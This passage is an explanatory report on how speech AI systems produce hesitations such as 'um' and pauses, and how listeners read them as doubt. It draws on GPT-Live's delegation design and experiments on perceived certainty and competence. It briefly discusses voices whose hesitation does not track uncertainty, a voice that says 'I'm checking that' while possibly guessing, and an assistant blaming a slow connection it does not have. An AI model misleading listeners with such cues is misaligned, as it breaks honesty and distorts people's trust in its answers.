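When experimenters add a pause to a recording, listeners draw conclusions about the speaker from it, and people can make the same mistake with speech systems. Hesitation can get into machine speech in four ways. A language model may write fillers into the text that a synthesiser reads aloud, or a speech model may pick up hesitation from recordings of people. A designer may use a sound to fill a real wait. Finally, a system may produce the sound when it estimates that its answer could be wrong. A single product can combine several of these.

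### Fillers written into the text

In a cascade, the synthesiser reads whatever the language model writes, so the simplest way to make the voice hesitate is to write "um" into the text. *Enhancing Naturalness in LLM-Generated Utterances through Disfluency Insertion* (Hassan, Lison and Halvorsen, 2024) mentions an early system, from 2010, that added disfluencies by hand-written rules. It also mentions a later one that inserted repetitions or restarts at random positions in fluent sentences, so a listener could learn nothing about the answer from them.

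Hassan and colleagues wanted more lifelike placement of disfluencies, partly for virtual characters with whom professionals practise difficult conversations, such as interviews with abused children. They took transcripts of the Switchboard telephone calls and made a fluent copy of each sentence by deleting its disfluencies. With about 32,500 of these pairs, they fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model (that is, trained it further on a narrow task), to turn the fluent version back into the disfluent one. The speech synthesiser Bark then read the results aloud.

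On 3,610 new sentences, the model's disfluencies covered 86% of the disfluent words in the human originals, but only 52% of the words it made disfluent matched the originals, because it added too many (7.4 per sentence, compared with 4.2 in the human speech). Forty-one people listened to ten invented conversations, five with inserted disfluencies and five without. They rated the disfluent ones as more spontaneous (2.91 out of 5, against 2.58) and slightly less intelligible (4.23 against 4.42). The two sets had different scripts, which may account for some of the difference. The listeners did not rate how sure of themselves the speakers sounded.

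The model that inserts the disfluencies receives only the fluent sentence. Its input is "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" whether the model that wrote the sentence would give that year on every attempt or on only four attempts in ten. The inserting model may well put an "um" just before the date, where a person might, but it has no information that would let it do so more often when the date is doubtful.

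Developers can now get a similar result by prompting, without training anything. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, gives advice on this in *Prompting voice agents to sound more realistic*. It has found that a general request for natural speech, even one that mentions "uhs" and "ums", usually still produces polished prose, so it recommends pairs of examples instead. One pair labels "I can definitely handle that for you" as bad and replaces it with "Yeah, um so, I can do that, no problem". The agent is equally able to do the job in both versions, but the replacement sounds less sure because it drops "definitely" and adds an "um".

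An agent that says "um" and then carries on at full speed sounds fake, so LiveKit's sample prompt also requires a tag for a 300-millisecond pause after every standalone "um", followed by the word "so". Clark and Fox Tree took the delays that follow "um" as evidence that speakers foresee trouble. Here the delay occurs because the prompt requires it, so a researcher who measured only the audio could find the human pattern even though the system had not predicted any trouble.

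In this set-up, unlike Hassan and colleagues' pipeline, the same language model writes both the answer and the "um", so its uncertainty could influence where the fillers go. LiveKit's prompt encourages fillers throughout by telling the model to imagine itself chatting in a coffee shop, and it includes no instruction to match them to uncertainty. Any link between the two would be accidental, and someone would have to measure it to know whether it exists.

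### Hesitation learned from recordings

A speech system can learn to say "um" from recordings of people who say it, without anyone writing it into the text. Block, a payments company, released a voice model called Dessa as a research preview in October 2026. According to Block's *Dessa* page, its researchers trained the model from scratch on recorded human conversation, with no text. Dessa is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time, and Block says it had to learn pauses, breathing and inflection along with the language. Croucher (2026) writes in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* that Dessa keeps the sighs, giggles and stumbles of the speech it learned from. Croucher also notes that Block hand-picked the demonstrations, so they show what Dessa can do but not how often it hesitates, or over what.

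Speech models of this kind typically learn by predicting the next short stretch of sound from the sound so far. In recordings of people, an "um" is more likely after a hard question or before an uncommon word, so a model that predicts well will tend to put its own "ums" in similar places. But while a person says "um" because they are having trouble, the model says it because the conversation resembles others in which people had trouble.

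A system that imitates human speech can hesitate when it already has the answer, or reply promptly when it lacks the information. Most people would hesitate if asked to multiply 17 by 24, so a good imitator might hesitate too, even with a calculator's answer already available. A railway clerk who knows the timetable will give the time of the next train straight away. A model that has learned to talk like the clerk, but has no timetable, may give a time just as promptly and be wrong.

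Learned and scripted hesitation can also occur together. NVIDIA's PersonaPlex is a full-duplex model that reproduces interruptions and conversational rhythm, and developers can give it any role in a text prompt. A developer could prompt such a model to play a nervous trainee and get more hesitation than usual, without changing the information available to it.

### Sounds that fill a wait

Callers wonder whether anyone is there when a phone line goes silent during a lookup. LiveKit's sample prompt therefore has the agent narrate its lookups with "Hmm, let me just check that", a half-second pause and a drawn-out "Ooone second here". If a lookup really is under way, this is delay-covering hesitation.

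AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk in which the speech researcher Neil Zeghidour demonstrated a more elaborate version. The system sends a request, keeps talking while it waits, and works the result into its speech. In the demonstration, a travel agent's voice described Tokyo's skyscrapers and shrines before moving on to places to stay. This is difficult because the model has to fill a wait of unknown length.

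Clark and Fox Tree argue that people choose between "uh" and "um" by how long a delay they expect. If so, a voice model with no estimate of the delay can't choose the same way, and its "um" may be followed by a long delay or by none.

### Hesitation triggered by an estimate of error

In uncertainty-linked hesitation, the system first estimates how likely its answer is to be wrong, for example by generating the answer ten times and counting how many results agree. If fewer than seven agree, say, it adds an "um". The listener can then take the "um" as a sign that the answer may be wrong, though the sign is only as reliable as the estimate. Neither LiveKit's advice nor Block's account of Dessa includes such a trigger.

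### How GPT-Live talks while another model works

ChatGPT's voice feature shows how hard it can be to work out which route produced a given "um". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced the current family of voice models on 8 July 2026, when more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through voice and dictation. McNeal's *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (2026) reports that by November nearly all voice users were on GPT-Live, and that OpenAI planned to retire the two older voice modes on 11 December. An update, GPT-Live-1.1, reached paying subscribers in October and outside developers in November, according to *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

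The original ChatGPT voice was a cascade. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio in a single model but still worked in turns, and used a separate detector to judge from silence when the user had finished. GPT-Live has no such detector in the path of the audio. The model takes in sound continuously while producing its own, and many times a second it can speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. In a cascade, a silence before the reply usually meant that some component was still working, but in GPT-Live it may be a pause that the model produced, just as it produces words.

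The voice model leaves harder work to a backend model, a handoff that OpenAI calls delegation. It goes roughly like this:

1. A user asks, for example, whether an order has shipped. The voice model outputs a special marker that requests backend work.
2. The backend model receives the request with the context of the conversation. In ChatGPT this was GPT-5.5 at launch; developers who build on GPT-Live can choose another model.
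3. The backend reasons, searches or uses tools. Meanwhile the voice model can talk, listen or stay quiet.
4. The backend returns its result as text, and the voice model puts it into spoken words.

OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the audio travels on its own path, so a slow tool delays its own result but not the speech. They still worked to make the backend fast, for instance by sending it the conversation so far before it receives a request, because the voice can cover a short wait but not an arbitrarily long one.

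OpenAI lets developers control much of what users hear while they wait. By default, the voice model acknowledges a request when it delegates it. According to OpenAI's delegation guide, a developer who runs the backend can delay this acknowledgement (by 800 milliseconds in the guide's example) and cancel it by sending a silent update before it starts, though the model may still speak. The developer can also send progress reports, marking each one for the model to say aloud or keep for later replies. A suitable spoken report is "I'm checking the available appointments."

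OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* explains how to instruct the voice model itself. Its starting template includes the line "Do not guess the result while waiting", and OpenAI advises having the voice wait for the backend before it states a price or confirms a booking. Two sample prompts for a coding assistant differ in how much the assistant says while it waits. In one, it says "Okay, looking it up" and then stays silent until the result arrives. In the other, it chats, but only about progress the backend has verified, and the prompt tells it not to pad the wait.

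OpenAI also warns developers that a spoken "I'm checking that" does not confirm that backend work has started. The phrase and the marker that requests the work are separate outputs, and the voice model can produce one without the other. A caller who hears "I'm checking that", waits two seconds and gets an answer may therefore have heard a guess. The backend may also finish its work without the caller ever hearing the result, perhaps because of an interruption.

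The sounds and phrases described so far at least cover an actual wait, but one sample prompt asks for hesitation as a matter of style. Jules, a partner for brainstorming at a whiteboard, should speak with "a relaxed, musing cadence, and little thinking pauses". The prompt sets no condition on the pauses, so Jules should sound thoughtful whether the next idea took a long search or was ready at once. Another sample character, who is listening to a friend's funny story, should start with "a little involuntary giggle". People trust an involuntary giggle as a sign of amusement because it isn't produced on request, and they trust a thinking pause for the same reason.

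OpenAI's guide also suggests that its writers know how much small sounds can convey. The prompt for a fractions tutor specifies quiet murmurs of "mm-hm" that don't reveal whether the learner's answer is right. Otherwise, a child could tell from the murmur that something had gone wrong.

In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice* (2026), Becca Caddy, who disliked the voice, reported lots of "umms" and "hmms", drawn-out "yeeeahs", sounds like breaths and sighs, and pauses halfway through a thought. This is one person's observation, so it can't show how common the sounds are across users or what causes them.

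OpenAI's publications don't settle what causes these hesitations either. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the training data only broadly, as public internet material, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. The newsletter The Batch, in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, architectural details or latency measurements. The "umms" that Caddy heard could come from recorded speech, OpenAI's instructions to the model, real waits, or a mixture of these.

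### A test for decorative hesitation

One can find out whether hesitation tracks doubt without knowing how the system works inside. Hold the wording of the answer and the setting fixed, change how uncertain the system is, and see whether the hesitation changes. The setting includes the question, the voice, the developer's instructions and the state of the network. Hesitation is unrelated to uncertainty, in the sense that matters here, if

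P(hesitation | same wording, same setting, system sure) = P(hesitation | same wording, same setting, system unsure)

The wording has to stay fixed because a system may also express doubt in words. If it says "um, possibly 1869" when unsure and "1869" when sure, the listener can already tell from "possibly" that it is unsure, so comparing the two answers wouldn't show whether the "um" adds anything.

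Hesitation that doesn't change with uncertainty may still reflect a real wait. Testing for this requires a further comparison that keeps the uncertainty the same and varies how long the system takes to get its answer. If the hesitation changes, it is covering a delay or resulting from one. Hesitation that changes in neither comparison is decorative.

An experimenter could invent a company and give the system two short notes about it. In the first condition, both notes give 1974 as its founding year, and in the second, one gives 1974 and the other 1976. The experimenter then asks for the year many times, confirms that the system's answers vary more when the notes conflict, keeps only the replies that give 1974 in the same words, and compares how many of those in each condition contain a hesitation. If the true hesitation rates were 20% when the notes agree and 30% when they conflict, about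 290 of these replies in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The test applies to a pattern over many replies, because no one can tell from a single "um" whether it was decorative.

### Imitation that inherits a faint correlation

A model such as Dessa, which learned from people who hesitate over hard questions, may hesitate more before its wrong answers even if its own uncertainty doesn't affect its speech. Suppose such a model answers 1,000 questions, half on obscure topics and half on familiar ones. It gets more of the obscure questions wrong, and it also says "um" more often on them, because people do. Within each group, however, it is just as likely to say "um" before a right answer as before a wrong one. The figures below are invented.

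| Questions | Asked | Wrong answers | Answers with "um" | Wrong answers with "um" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obscure | 500 | 150 | 150 | 45 |
| Familiar | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 50 |

Over all the questions, 25% of the answers with an "um" are wrong, compared with about 19% of the others. This difference arises because "um" is more common on obscure topics, where 30% of answers are wrong with or without it, than on familiar ones, where 10% are. The "um" only indicates that the topic is obscure, which the questioner can often tell without it. Because the test holds the question fixed, it would correctly classify this hesitation as decorative, whereas a simple count of "ums" and errors would not.

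Dessa's hesitation might also have a real link to its uncertainty, even when the question stays the same. Dessa learned its facts and its manner of speaking from the same conversations, and the speakers may have stumbled over exactly the facts it learned least well. Its hesitation would then not be strictly decorative, but it could still be nearly useless as a signal. If 22% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones began with "um", an "um" would raise the estimated chance of error from 20% to only about 22%. Such a small difference is also hard to detect, and an experimenter would need about 6,500 replies in each condition to distinguish hesitation rates of 20% and 22% as reliably as before.

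### A delay caused by network load

Uberti and Malkani describe several ways that audio transport can affect how GPT-Live sounds. If audio packets arrive late, the software can subtly stretch the speech to prevent a gap, then play it faster to catch up. Distant or crowded data centres add delay. When the engineers tested the system on real traffic before launch, with its output hidden from users, a supporting component reached its limit earlier than expected and delays built up.

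A user at a busy hour might thus hear a longer silence before an answer, or a slightly drawn-out vowel in the middle of it. These are hesitations by the definition used so far, but they would be the same however sure the system was of the answer. They aren't decorative, because network congestion is actually delaying the speech. A "hmm" that the voice adds to cover the gap is delay-covering.

The case is less clear when the wait comes from the backend model, which may take longer over a question because it is uncertain. Uncertainty can then affect hesitation by changing the wait. An experimenter who controls the backend can test whether this is the only link by holding every result until exactly three seconds have passed. If certain and uncertain answers then come with equal amounts of hesitation, the hesitation depended on the length of the wait rather than directly on the model's uncertainty.

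### One model speaks and another is unsure

Whenever GPT-Live delegates, the voice model produces the hesitation, but any uncertainty about the answer is in the backend model. Similarly, when a witness testifies through an interpreter, the interpreter's "um" usually means trouble with the translation, and the witness may be completely certain.

The backend can pass its doubt to the voice model by stating it in text. OpenAI's guide to delegation describes a setup in which developers send the voice model updates as plain text, with no separate field for a confidence score. The guide's sample instructions for the backend include telling the voice model when an outcome is unclear. If the backend returns "probably 1869, but the sources conflict", the voice model can express that doubt in words. But if the backend returns only "1869", the voice model receives the same text whether the backend was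 99% or 55% sure, so when the waits are also equal, the voice model's hesitation can't depend on how sure the backend was.

An "um" that comes before the result is even less connected to the answer, because the voice model doesn't have an answer yet. The model might be uncertain about something else, such as whether the caller said "B" or "D" in an order number, and its hesitation might track that. The test therefore has to specify whose uncertainty changes, and about what. Hesitation that depends only on how clearly the question came through to the voice model would help someone decide whether to repeat the question, but not whether to trust a date in the answer.

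GPT-Live answers some questions from its own knowledge instead of delegating them. The same model then produces both the answer and the speech, so its hesitation could be linked to its uncertainty. A listener cannot reliably tell whether GPT-Live delegated a question.

### Tests of deployed systems

OpenAI has evaluated GPT-Live extensively, but not for the effects of its own hesitations. Human raters preferred the conversational quality of GPT-Live-1, the larger of the two models, to that of Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7% of comparisons, as The Batch reports. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 45.3% for the older system. The system card covers disallowed content and the results of deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026)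 adds benchmarks for turn-taking, speed of response and customer-service tasks. Some of these test how well the system copes with the user's hesitation, using requests that contain pauses and self-corrections.

None of these evaluations varies how uncertain GPT-Live is to see whether its hesitation changes. Block's page on Dessa describes no such test either. An outside group may have run one on some deployed voice system, but neither company mentions it. The raters' preferences can't replace such a test, because a voice could win a comparison of naturalness by hesitating wherever a person would, regardless of how uncertain the system was.

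Cost is unlikely to prevent such a test. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September 2026 at five cents a minute for the voice model. If each question and reply took half a minute, the voice model would cost about $15 for the 580 replies needed to detect a difference between 20% and 30%, and about $325 for the 13,000 needed to detect a difference of two percentage points. The backend model would cost extra.

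## How synthetic hesitation changes perceived confidence and competence

Listeners think a synthetic voice sounds unsure when it hesitates. Researchers have tested this for more than a decade, and have found it whenever they asked listeners how sure the voice sounded. The finding matters because a machine's "um" can mislead people only if they draw a conclusion from it, and people who know they are listening to a machine might have drawn none.

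How much this matters depends on three outcomes that people often treat as one. Perceived certainty is how sure the voice sounds. Perceived competence is how capable the system seems, in general or at a particular task. Acceptance is whether the listener believes a particular statement, for instance when they write down a date without checking it.

Hesitation can make a speaker seem less confident without making them seem less competent or leading listeners to reject the answer. A consultant who says "um" before naming a rare disease may sound unsure and still seem highly competent. Someone who hears an assistant say "Um, 1869" may think the answer sounds doubtful but write it down anyway because they have no better candidate. If this person accepts any answer they think is more than 60% likely to be right, an "um" that lowers their estimate from 90% to 70% would clearly lower a rating of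 certainty, but they would still accept the answer.

Most of the experiments measure perceived certainty. A few measure perceived competence, and very few measure acceptance.

### Doubt in a one-word answer

The simplest experiments used a robot that names fruit and vegetables. In *Disfluencies and Uncertainty Perception* (2013), Wollermann, Lasarcyk and colleagues made its voice with VocalTractLab, a program that computes speech from a simulated vocal tract. Listeners heard a person ask the robot in German "What do you see?" and the robot answer, for example, "Bananas". The pause before the answer was either one second or about five seconds, with or without a 0.37-second "uh".

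Seventy-four students rated how certain each answer sounded on a five-point scale. Answers with either an "uh" or a long wait sounded less certain than plain ones, and answers with both sounded the least certain. The effects of the brief "uh" and the four extra seconds of silence did not differ significantly. In a second study, Wollermann and colleagues found that a rising pitch had a stronger effect than a delay. Ratings of certainty were almost unrelated to ratings of naturalness, so the students weren't simply marking down answers that sounded odd.

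In *On the role of disfluent speech for uncertainty in articulatory speech synthesis*, Bellinghausen, Fangmeier and colleagues (2019) combined all three cues in a test with 36 students. Answers with all three sounded less certain than answers with any one alone, but adding a long pause to an "uh" made no significant difference.

For *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* (2024), Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues then played the same recordings to 28 autistic and 28 non-autistic adults. The table gives the listeners' average ratings, from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). A long pause lasts four seconds instead of one.

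| Cues in the robot's answer | Autistic listeners | Non-autistic listeners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.21 | 4.14 |
| Long pause | 3.11 | 3.32 |
| Strongly rising pitch | 3.07 | 2.39 |
| "Uh" | 2.75 | 2.21 |
| "Uh" and long pause | 2.32 | 1.96 |
| Long pause and rising pitch | 2.25 | 1.79 |
| "Uh" and rising pitch | 2.07 | 1.75 |
| All three | 1.68 | 1.50 |

Across both groups, the "uh" lowered the average rating from 4.18 to 2.48, while three extra seconds of silence lowered it only to 3.21. Brennan and Williams had found that a person's filler affects listeners beyond the delay it causes, and the same seems to be true of a robot's.

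The researchers describe the effects of the cues as additive, meaning only that more cues produce more perceived doubt. If the separate effects summed, answers with all three cues would have an average rating of about 0.1, below the bottom of the scale. The actual average was 1.59. An "uh" alone makes the robot sound quite unsure, so there is limited room for other cues to lower the rating.

These experiments gave listeners a reason to look for doubt. Bellinghausen and colleagues (2024) presented a scenario in which a robot recognised objects with a certain level of confidence and could express uncertainty in its answers. Listeners who accept this premise are right to treat the robot's "uh" as a sign of doubt, because in the scenario uncertainty causes it. The ratings therefore show that people can interpret the cues when they believe a machine can be uncertain. They are weaker evidence that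 people would hear doubt in an assistant's "um" without such a prompt.

### Autistic and non-autistic listeners

Bellinghausen and colleagues expected autistic adults to hear less doubt in the robot's voice, because earlier research suggested that they find it harder to interpret emotions and intentions from tone of voice. The autistic listeners did rate the hesitant answers as slightly more certain, except when the only cue was a long pause, but the difference between the groups was not significant in the main test (p = 0.16). When the researchers pooled all the hesitant answers, the groups' averages were 2.46 and 2.13 (p = 0.043), a difference that is not significant after correction for their dozen comparisons.

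Each participant heard each combination of cues only once, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Autistic listeners took longer to rate the hesitant answers (4.3 seconds compared with 3.4), though this difference was also not significant after correction. The researchers note that autistic adults often work out other people's states of mind by conscious reasoning, and that most experiments allow them to do so. They may have less chance to do this in a live conversation with a voice assistant, where the next sentence soon follows.

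### Doubt in whole sentences

Székely, Mendelson and Gustafson (2017), in *Synthesising Uncertainty*, built a neural voice entirely from spontaneous conversation. It could say "um", draw words out, and vary its vocal effort (roughly, how forcefully it spoke). Listeners judged statements of the speaker's beliefs to be less certain when the voice had low vocal effort, used fillers, or drew out function words such as "the". The effect of drawing out a word depended on vocal effort and on whether the sentence also had a filler, so a designer who wants a voice to convey a particular level of doubt can't choose each cue separately.

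Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022), in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, compared how strongly "uh", pitch and speed affect how confident a voice sounds. They trained a neural voice on 25 unscripted monologues by an Irish man and had it say eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version". Each sentence had an "uh" at the start, an "uh" in the middle, or none, and was produced in every combination of three pitches and three speeds. The analysis included 34 listeners, who rated the resulting 216 clips on a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident".

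Listeners rated clips as most confident when they were fast and low-pitched with no filler, and least confident when they were slow and high-pitched with an "uh" in the middle. Whether and where the filler appeared had the largest effect (F = 598, compared with 99 for pitch and 52 for speed). F compares the variation between conditions with the variation that the conditions don't explain. Listeners distinguished between low and medium pitch only in sentences without an "uh".

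This ranking of the cues depends partly on how much each cue varied. Some clips had an "uh" and others had none, but speaking rate differed by less than 20%, from an average of 3.2 syllables a second in the slowest clips to 3.8 in the fastest. A larger difference in speed might have had more effect.

The slider's labels are a bigger problem. A sentence with an "uh" in it is hesitant by definition, so a listener could move the slider towards "very hesitant" just to describe the sound, without thinking the speaker had any doubts.

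*Synthesis after a couple PINTs* (Elmers, O'Mahony and Székely, 2023) tested how pause-internal phonetic particles (PINTs), which include silences, breaths, tongue clicks and fillers, affect how certain a synthetic voice sounds. Fifty British listeners heard the voice give opinions about paintings and answered the question "How certain does the speaker sound?" on a scale from 1 ("completely uncertain") to 7 ("completely certain"). The average rating was 5.90 for sentences with no added pause, 4.31 for those with a long silence, 3.72 for those with a silence followed by "um", and 3.51 when a tongue click and a breath came after the "um".

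Elmers and colleagues had expected the click to make the speaker sound more certain, because people sometimes click their tongue when they find the word they want, but it made no significant difference. The "um" again lowered ratings more than silence did. Still, sentences with an "um" were rated near the middle of the scale, so on average listeners thought the speaker had some doubts but wasn't guessing.

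The voice was trained on about three hours of recorded lectures by one Yale lecturer, who spent some 40% of the time on pauses, breaths and fillers. Elmers and colleagues also trained a version without marking where these occurred. On five test sentences, this version still spent 22% of its speaking time on them, compared with 38% for the lecturer. Listeners did not hear this version, but a developer who trains a voice on such a hesitant speaker may get one that sounds uncertain regardless of what it says.

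### Older voices and current ones

All of these voices are dated. With VocalTractLab, researchers had to adjust the simulated mouth and throat movements by hand for each word, and students in 2013 typically rated the results as middling for naturalness. The neural voices of 2022 and 2023 were trained on recordings and sounded much more like people. Still, Elmers and colleagues avoided versions with metallic reverberation, and their synthesiser limited them to single sentences.

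Speech synthesis has improved a great deal since then. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), listeners did worse than chance at detecting synthetic speech and were overconfident in their ability. Hesitation may partly explain this. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) took fillers, pauses, stutters and breathing sounds as signs of a human speaker, and some became suspicious when a voice was very clear.

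It is unclear whether hesitation matters more or less in current synthetic voices. People heard doubt in a crude voice that they knew belonged to a robot, so the effect doesn't depend on mistaking a machine for a person. A lifelike voice might strengthen the effect by leading listeners to judge the speaker as they would a human, or weaken it because an "um" stands out less in a voice that sounds relaxed throughout. The effect sizes reported here are therefore a poor guide to how much an "um" from ChatGPT affects listeners, though the direction is probably the same.

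If an "um" makes a machine seem more human, it could improve people's opinion of the machine while making it sound less sure. This is one reason to measure perceived competence separately from perceived confidence.

### How able a halting speaker seems

In *Pardon my disfluency*, Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely (2023) used 30- to 40-second clips of a synthetic voice, trained on a podcast about computer hardware, giving part of a science lecture or teaching an outdoor skill such as building a shelter. The clips in the main comparison contained four or eight repetitions, such as "we'll we'll discuss", with or without an "um" in between. Twenty listeners rated how competent, confident, sincere and friendly the speaker sounded, on scales from 1 to 7, and how much they would rely on the speaker to teach them something new.

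Adding "ums" made the speaker sound less confident (F = 5.86, p < 0.05) and made listeners less willing to rely on the speaker as a teacher (F = 9.96, p < 0.01). The "ums" had no significant effect on perceived general competence (p = 0.11), though with only 20 listeners, a modest effect could have gone undetected. The results still fit the idea that hesitation can make a voice sound less confident without making it seem much less competent.

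Repetitions lowered ratings more. Clips with eight of them were generally rated lower for confidence and competence than clips with four, especially if the speaker repeated words that people seldom repeat ("in, in this lecture") rather than ones they repeat more often ("the, the echoes"). Neither repetitions nor "ums" affected how friendly the speaker seemed.

The results for sincerity are hard to interpret. Kirkland and colleagues conclude that disfluent speech sounded less sincere, but also report that clips with eight common repetitions sounded more sincere than clips with four. They suggest that listeners may not have considered sincerity very relevant to a lecture. A lecturer on the expansion of the universe has no obvious reason to lie, while someone asked about a friend's cake might lie to be polite.

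A second experiment tested whether an excuse would help. Thirty-two people heard lecture clips with repetitions but no fillers. For half of them, the synthetic speaker also apologised briefly for being anxious. The table gives the average ratings of general competence.

| Repetitions in the clip | Without apology | With apology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.69 | 5.13 |
| Four | 4.69 | 5.19 |
| Eight, common | 4.13 | 4.63 |
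| Eight, unusual | 3.38 | 4.81 |

Eight unusual repetitions lowered perceived competence by 2.3 points without the apology but by 0.3 points with it, and none of the differences in the apology column was statistically significant. Kirkland and colleagues attribute this to discounting, meaning that once listeners had another cause for the stumbling, they stopped treating it as evidence about the speaker's ability. This implies that listeners had been reasoning about causes all along, even though the speaker was a computer program. Listeners who heard the apology also rated the voice as somewhat anxious, at 4.69 out of 7.

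Each group had only 16 people, and because the clips had no fillers, the experiment is only indirect evidence of how an excuse would change listeners' reactions to an "um". But the apology worked even though the voice had no anxiety to apologise for. An assistant that blames a slow connection might escape blame in the same way, whether or not the connection is slow. If it actually paused because it had no good answer, the excuse would lead listeners to ignore a useful warning.

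### Why a fluent agent lost ground

One experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) expected a disfluent agent to seem less competent, but found that it kept its reputation better than a fluent one.

The analysis covered 56 people in Ireland who played a picture game online with a speech agent. The agent's recorded lines used a synthetic voice built from an Irish man's spontaneous speech. Participants first saw a 30-second screen that read "Finding partner...", which was meant to suggest a live partner. The two partners then took turns naming a drawing for the other to select from a grid of simple drawings, such as a hammer, a car and a house. Each could see some squares that the other could not. The agent named its drawings fluently for 30 participants. For the other 26, it said "uh" or "um" before naming them.

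Participants filled in a questionnaire about the agent before and after the game. Nine of the items measured its competence and dependability. On these items, the change over the game differed between the two groups, F(1, 54) = 13.77, p < 0.001:

- **Fluent agent:** ratings fell, t(54) = 5.68, p < 0.001.
- **Disfluent agent:** ratings hardly changed, t(54) = 0.22, p = 0.83.

Jacka and colleagues report an effect size of 0.062 for this difference and label it partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation an effect explains. The label is probably wrong, because the F statistic implies a partial eta squared of about 0.20. The 0.062 may be generalised eta squared, which compares the effect with a larger total.

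Jacka and colleagues describe the disfluent agent as seeming more competent after the game. It did seem more competent than the fluent agent, but participants thought it no more competent than they had at the start, so the hesitation appears to have prevented a decline in perceived competence.

Jacka and colleagues suggest that the fluent agent lost ground because its manner didn't suit the game. The players could not see all of the same squares, so some difficulty was natural, and an agent that hesitated may have seemed more aware of this. Another possibility is that the fluent agent, whose speech was recorded, began to sound like a recording because it named every drawing without hesitation. But ratings of how human the agent seemed did not differ significantly between the groups, which counts against that explanation. The experimenters did not interview participants afterwards, so the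 reason remains unclear.

The agent's fluency also had no clear effect on how participants described drawings to it. When it was their turn to name a drawing, they sometimes had to say "the small ring" because the grid also contained a larger one. If they had thought one agent much more capable than the other, they might have described drawings differently to it. The estimate was too uncertain to show whether fluency affected their use of words like "small".

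The experiment can't show whether people believe what a hesitant agent tells them, because participants almost never had to take the agent's word for anything. When the agent said "um" and named a drawing, the participant looked for that drawing on the screen and selected it. Someone who asks an agent when the Suez Canal opened has no picture to look at and has to decide whether to rely on the date. In the questionnaire, participants also assessed the agent as a conversation partner, not whether any particular statement was true. A person could think the agent careful and dependable and still want to check a date it gave after an "um".

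The result is also compatible with the experiments on perceived certainty. Jacka and colleagues didn't ask how sure the agent sounded on each turn, so participants may have heard doubt in every "um" and thought it reasonable for a partner who couldn't see the whole grid. By contrast, the lecturer in the experiments by Kirkland and colleagues had no visible reason to hesitate and should have known the material. The effect of hesitation on perceived competence may therefore depend on whether the listener thinks a capable speaker would hesitate at that point.

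### Whether listeners accept the answer

Few experiments test whether hesitation affects people's acceptance of an answer. None of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here added fillers to spoken factual answers and recorded whether people believed the answers. Some related work shows why ratings of the voice can't substitute for measuring belief.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans interacted with a simulated language model. Participants who both read and heard its answers rated the information as more accurate than those who only read them. The study did not test whether hesitation affected these ratings.

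More is known about written hedges than about synthetic hesitation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes it as well established that hedges such as "might" and "possibly" lower readers' trust, and that confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers. An "um" may not have the same effect as a hedge, because it isn't part of what the system claims, and a listener can ignore it and remember only the answer that followed.

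Pauses may also affect one component of trust without affecting another. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), people felt more affective (emotional) trust in an agent that adapted its pauses to the conversation when it gave career support, with an average score of 5.45 compared with 4.73 for the ordinary version. The pauses had no detectable effect on cognitive trust, which concerns competence and accuracy. A designer who measured only affective trust might conclude that pauses make people trust an agent's advice more, when the pauses may only make people feel that the agent is listening.

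The closest test of acceptance is a master's thesis, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026). In the study, 34 people put 100 questions to a simulated voice assistant, which answered in a commercial synthetic voice after either 0.4 or 6 seconds of silence. After each answer, participants said whether they believed it. On average, they believed 68.2% of the answers, even though they knew that half were wrong.

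The delay made no statistically significant difference to belief. Participants believed about 69% of the fast answers and 67% of the slow ones, and the gap was similar for simple and complex questions. The published statistics imply a margin of error for the effect of a long delay that runs from a drop in belief of about six percentage points to a rise of about one. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. In the robot experiments, a shorter silence lowered perceived certainty by about a quarter of the scale. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that a drop in perceived certainty should not be treated as a drop in belief.

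Lavnikevich tested only silence. An "um" may have a larger effect, since it affected perceived certainty more than silence did in several of the experiments above. Its effect could also be smaller if people have learned to regard an assistant's "ums" as mere style.

A direct test would have a current synthetic voice speak the same right and wrong answers with and without an "um", and record which ones people believe. If responses varied as much as they did in Lavnikevich's experiment, about 95 people judging 100 answers each would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of three percentage points. The questions should be hard for people to answer themselves, because Lavnikevich's further analyses suggested that timing matters more when an answer is hard to judge. Participants should also be able to look an answer up. Someone who hears "Um, 1869" may be more likely to check the date than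 to reject it, and a choice between believing and disbelieving would miss that.

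## Why a machine's delay is taken for thought

A pause can make a voice sound unsure, which gives listeners a reason to check the answer. It can also make a machine seem to have thought carefully, which gives them a reason to trust the answer without checking. Most of the evidence that people mistake delay for thought comes from text chatbots, so it is unclear how much of it applies to a voice that says "um".

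### Deliberation, delay and display

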